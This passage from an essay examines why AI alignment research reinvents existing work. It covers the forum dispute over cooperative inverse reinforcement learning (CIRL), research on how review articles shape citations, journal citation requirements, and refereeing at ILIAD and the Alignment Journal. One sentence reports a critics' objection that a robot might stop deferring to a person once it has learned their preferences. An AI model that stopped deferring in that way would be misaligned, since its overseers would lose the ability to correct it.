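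Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL, and that he had spent more than 50 hours on it. He wished the community had spent less time on it, because it had occupied some of the field's best people. He thought critics were mostly responding to Russell, the paper's best-known author, who he said had publicly presented CIRL as solving much of the alignment problem. One of their objections was that a robot might stop deferring to a person once it had learned all it could about what that person wanted. Hadfield-Menell had also never corrected the misreading on LessWrong, where Habryka thought people would have engaged with him in depth.

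Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Hadfield-Menell at CHAI, partly agreed with both of them. He thought LessWrong had discussed CIRL a lot but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. But he said some researchers at CHAI had also treated CIRL as an algorithm, as had referees at machine-learning conferences, who harshly criticized a later CHAI paper on that basis. The referees made much the same mistake as the forum readers, even though they had the paper itself to read.

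The forums also had an accurate summary. In a series of posts on how AI systems might learn human values, Rohin Shah had explained that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint" for an aligned system, and linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell made the same point. Chan thought the misreading must have been common if Shah had to correct it.

The most useful part of the exchange is probably Chan's suggestion that someone could have improved the discussion substantially with about 25 hours of work, by using CIRL to analyse a proposal that forum readers already cared about, such as Christiano's iterated amplification. People seldom understand a framework or a precedent until they see it applied. A reviewer who names Tennenholtz tells readers where to look, but LaVictoire and colleagues also showed exactly where his rule fails and theirs doesn't.

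This dispute shows that forum readers can know of an academic idea and discuss it for years without building on it in the way its inventor hoped. It isn't evidence about how often reinvention happens, because nobody involved accused LessWrong users of reinventing CIRL.

### What reviews do to the papers they cover

If Chan is right, many people on LessWrong knew CIRL mainly from other people's accounts of it. Academics rely on second-hand accounts too. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, studied what happens to papers after a review article cites them, using data on close to six million articles (McMahan, 2021, *Review papers and the creative destruction of the research literature*). The only reviews they counted were those in the Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to survey their fields. This left out many other reviews, so they expected to underestimate the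 effects.

One study found that papers generally lose a large share of their future citations after a review cites them, because later authors cite the review instead. The few papers that gain attention tend to connect separate groups of researchers and not to have been central before the review. Afterwards, people see the whole subject as organised around these papers.

How much a review helps a precedent therefore depends on how the reviewer treats it. If the reviewer presents the hypothetical 1974 theorem about inspecting machines as the link between alignment and operations research, the paper containing it could become one of the few that everyone in the area cites. If the reviewer lists it among fifty others, readers may cite the review without ever opening the paper. If the reviewer leaves it out, it may become even harder to notice, because the review now defines the subject. McMahan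 wrote on the blog Impact of Social Sciences that reviews shape new subfields "through the eyes of their authors".

The forum reviews probably have weaker effects than Annual Reviews articles, which are authoritative and easy to cite. Few people would cite Larks in place of a paper. But readers can still read a summary instead of the original, and the number of people who clicked on links in Shah's newsletter hardly changed while its readership doubled.

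### Remedies that act on authors

If the trouble lies in habits and incentives, it makes more sense to change what authors have to do than what they can read. The simplest way is to require authors to discuss earlier work. Jia and colleagues compared medical journals with and without such a requirement. Some of the journals explicitly required authors to cite a systematic review, while others referred them to CONSORT, a reporting guideline that recommends it.

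| Journal's policy | Trials | Share citing a systematic review |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1,346 | 56.0% |
| Refers authors to CONSORT | 2,515 | 56.6% |
| Explicit requirement | 142 | 61.3% |

After adjusting for other differences between the trials, Jia and colleagues found no association between a journal's policy and whether authors cited a review. They suspected that journals didn't enforce their rules. Only 142 trials were under an explicit requirement, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Citation of reviews roughly doubled over the period, while funders, campaigners and journals were all pressing for it, so authors' habits can change. The study can't show which of these pressures worked.

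CONSORT lets researchers who find no similar trials say so instead of citing a review. The same option would suit alignment research, where a forum writer who finds no earlier work could say so and list the terms they searched for. The people who rediscovered the matching rule had already searched for earlier work, so a compulsory section on related work would have helped them little. But if they had noted that they searched for "quining", any game theorist who read the note would have seen what they were missing.

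A referee from the right field could have told the researchers directly about the earlier work. This has happened at least once in agent foundations, when Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory and recognised ideas that philosophers already had. Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not be enough, as with the referees who misread CIRL.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) described an attempt to bring refereeing to theoretical alignment research. The two organised ILIAD, a conference that drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024, and wanted its proceedings to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. They listed criticisms on both sides, including that alignment researchers are "often re-inventing the wheel", and thought many of them contained substantial truth.

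The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had asked each author to review two other submissions, chosen at random, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise. This was a poor way to find precedents, since the reviewers came from the same small group as the authors and didn't necessarily know the paper's subject.

For the second issue, in 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper received another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public account of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The Alignment Journal later published three of these as examples. In one, an anonymous reviewer calls a result about neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which authors seldom say about their own work.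 In another, Rif Saurous explains which part of a model comes from earlier research.

The third example is from agent foundations. Daniel Herrmann reviews Abram Demski's work on when an agent that uses updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, will trust itself and not want to modify itself. Herrmann explains the assumptions clearly and warns that the framework suits some decision theories better than others, but the only earlier writer he names is Yudkowsky. McClennen's theory of resolute choice also deals with whether to stand by one's earlier plans, so a sentence comparing it with Demski's work would have been useful. The journal's founders chose these three examples to show the value of the format, and three are too few to establish how often reviewers spot precedents.

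The journal has a better chance of finding the right referees. Its founders planned to draw heavily on neighbouring disciplines, to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, and to let researchers volunteer for papers that interest them. The senior editors announced in 2026 include Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme developed on the forums. Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory and social choice, is on the advisory board. Advisors don't normally handle papers, but he would probably know who could review work on programs that read each other's code.

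However, the reviewer abstracts will accompany only accepted papers. If a referee recommends rejection because an economist proved the theorem in 1985, forum readers won't learn about the earlier proof unless the author or the referee tells them. Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory became public only because he wrote a blog post.

The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. None of these would show whether refereeing reduces reinvention, but the journal could measure that fairly easily. It requires every submission to be available as a preprint, so the editors could compare each paper's reference list before and after review and count how many papers gained an older source.
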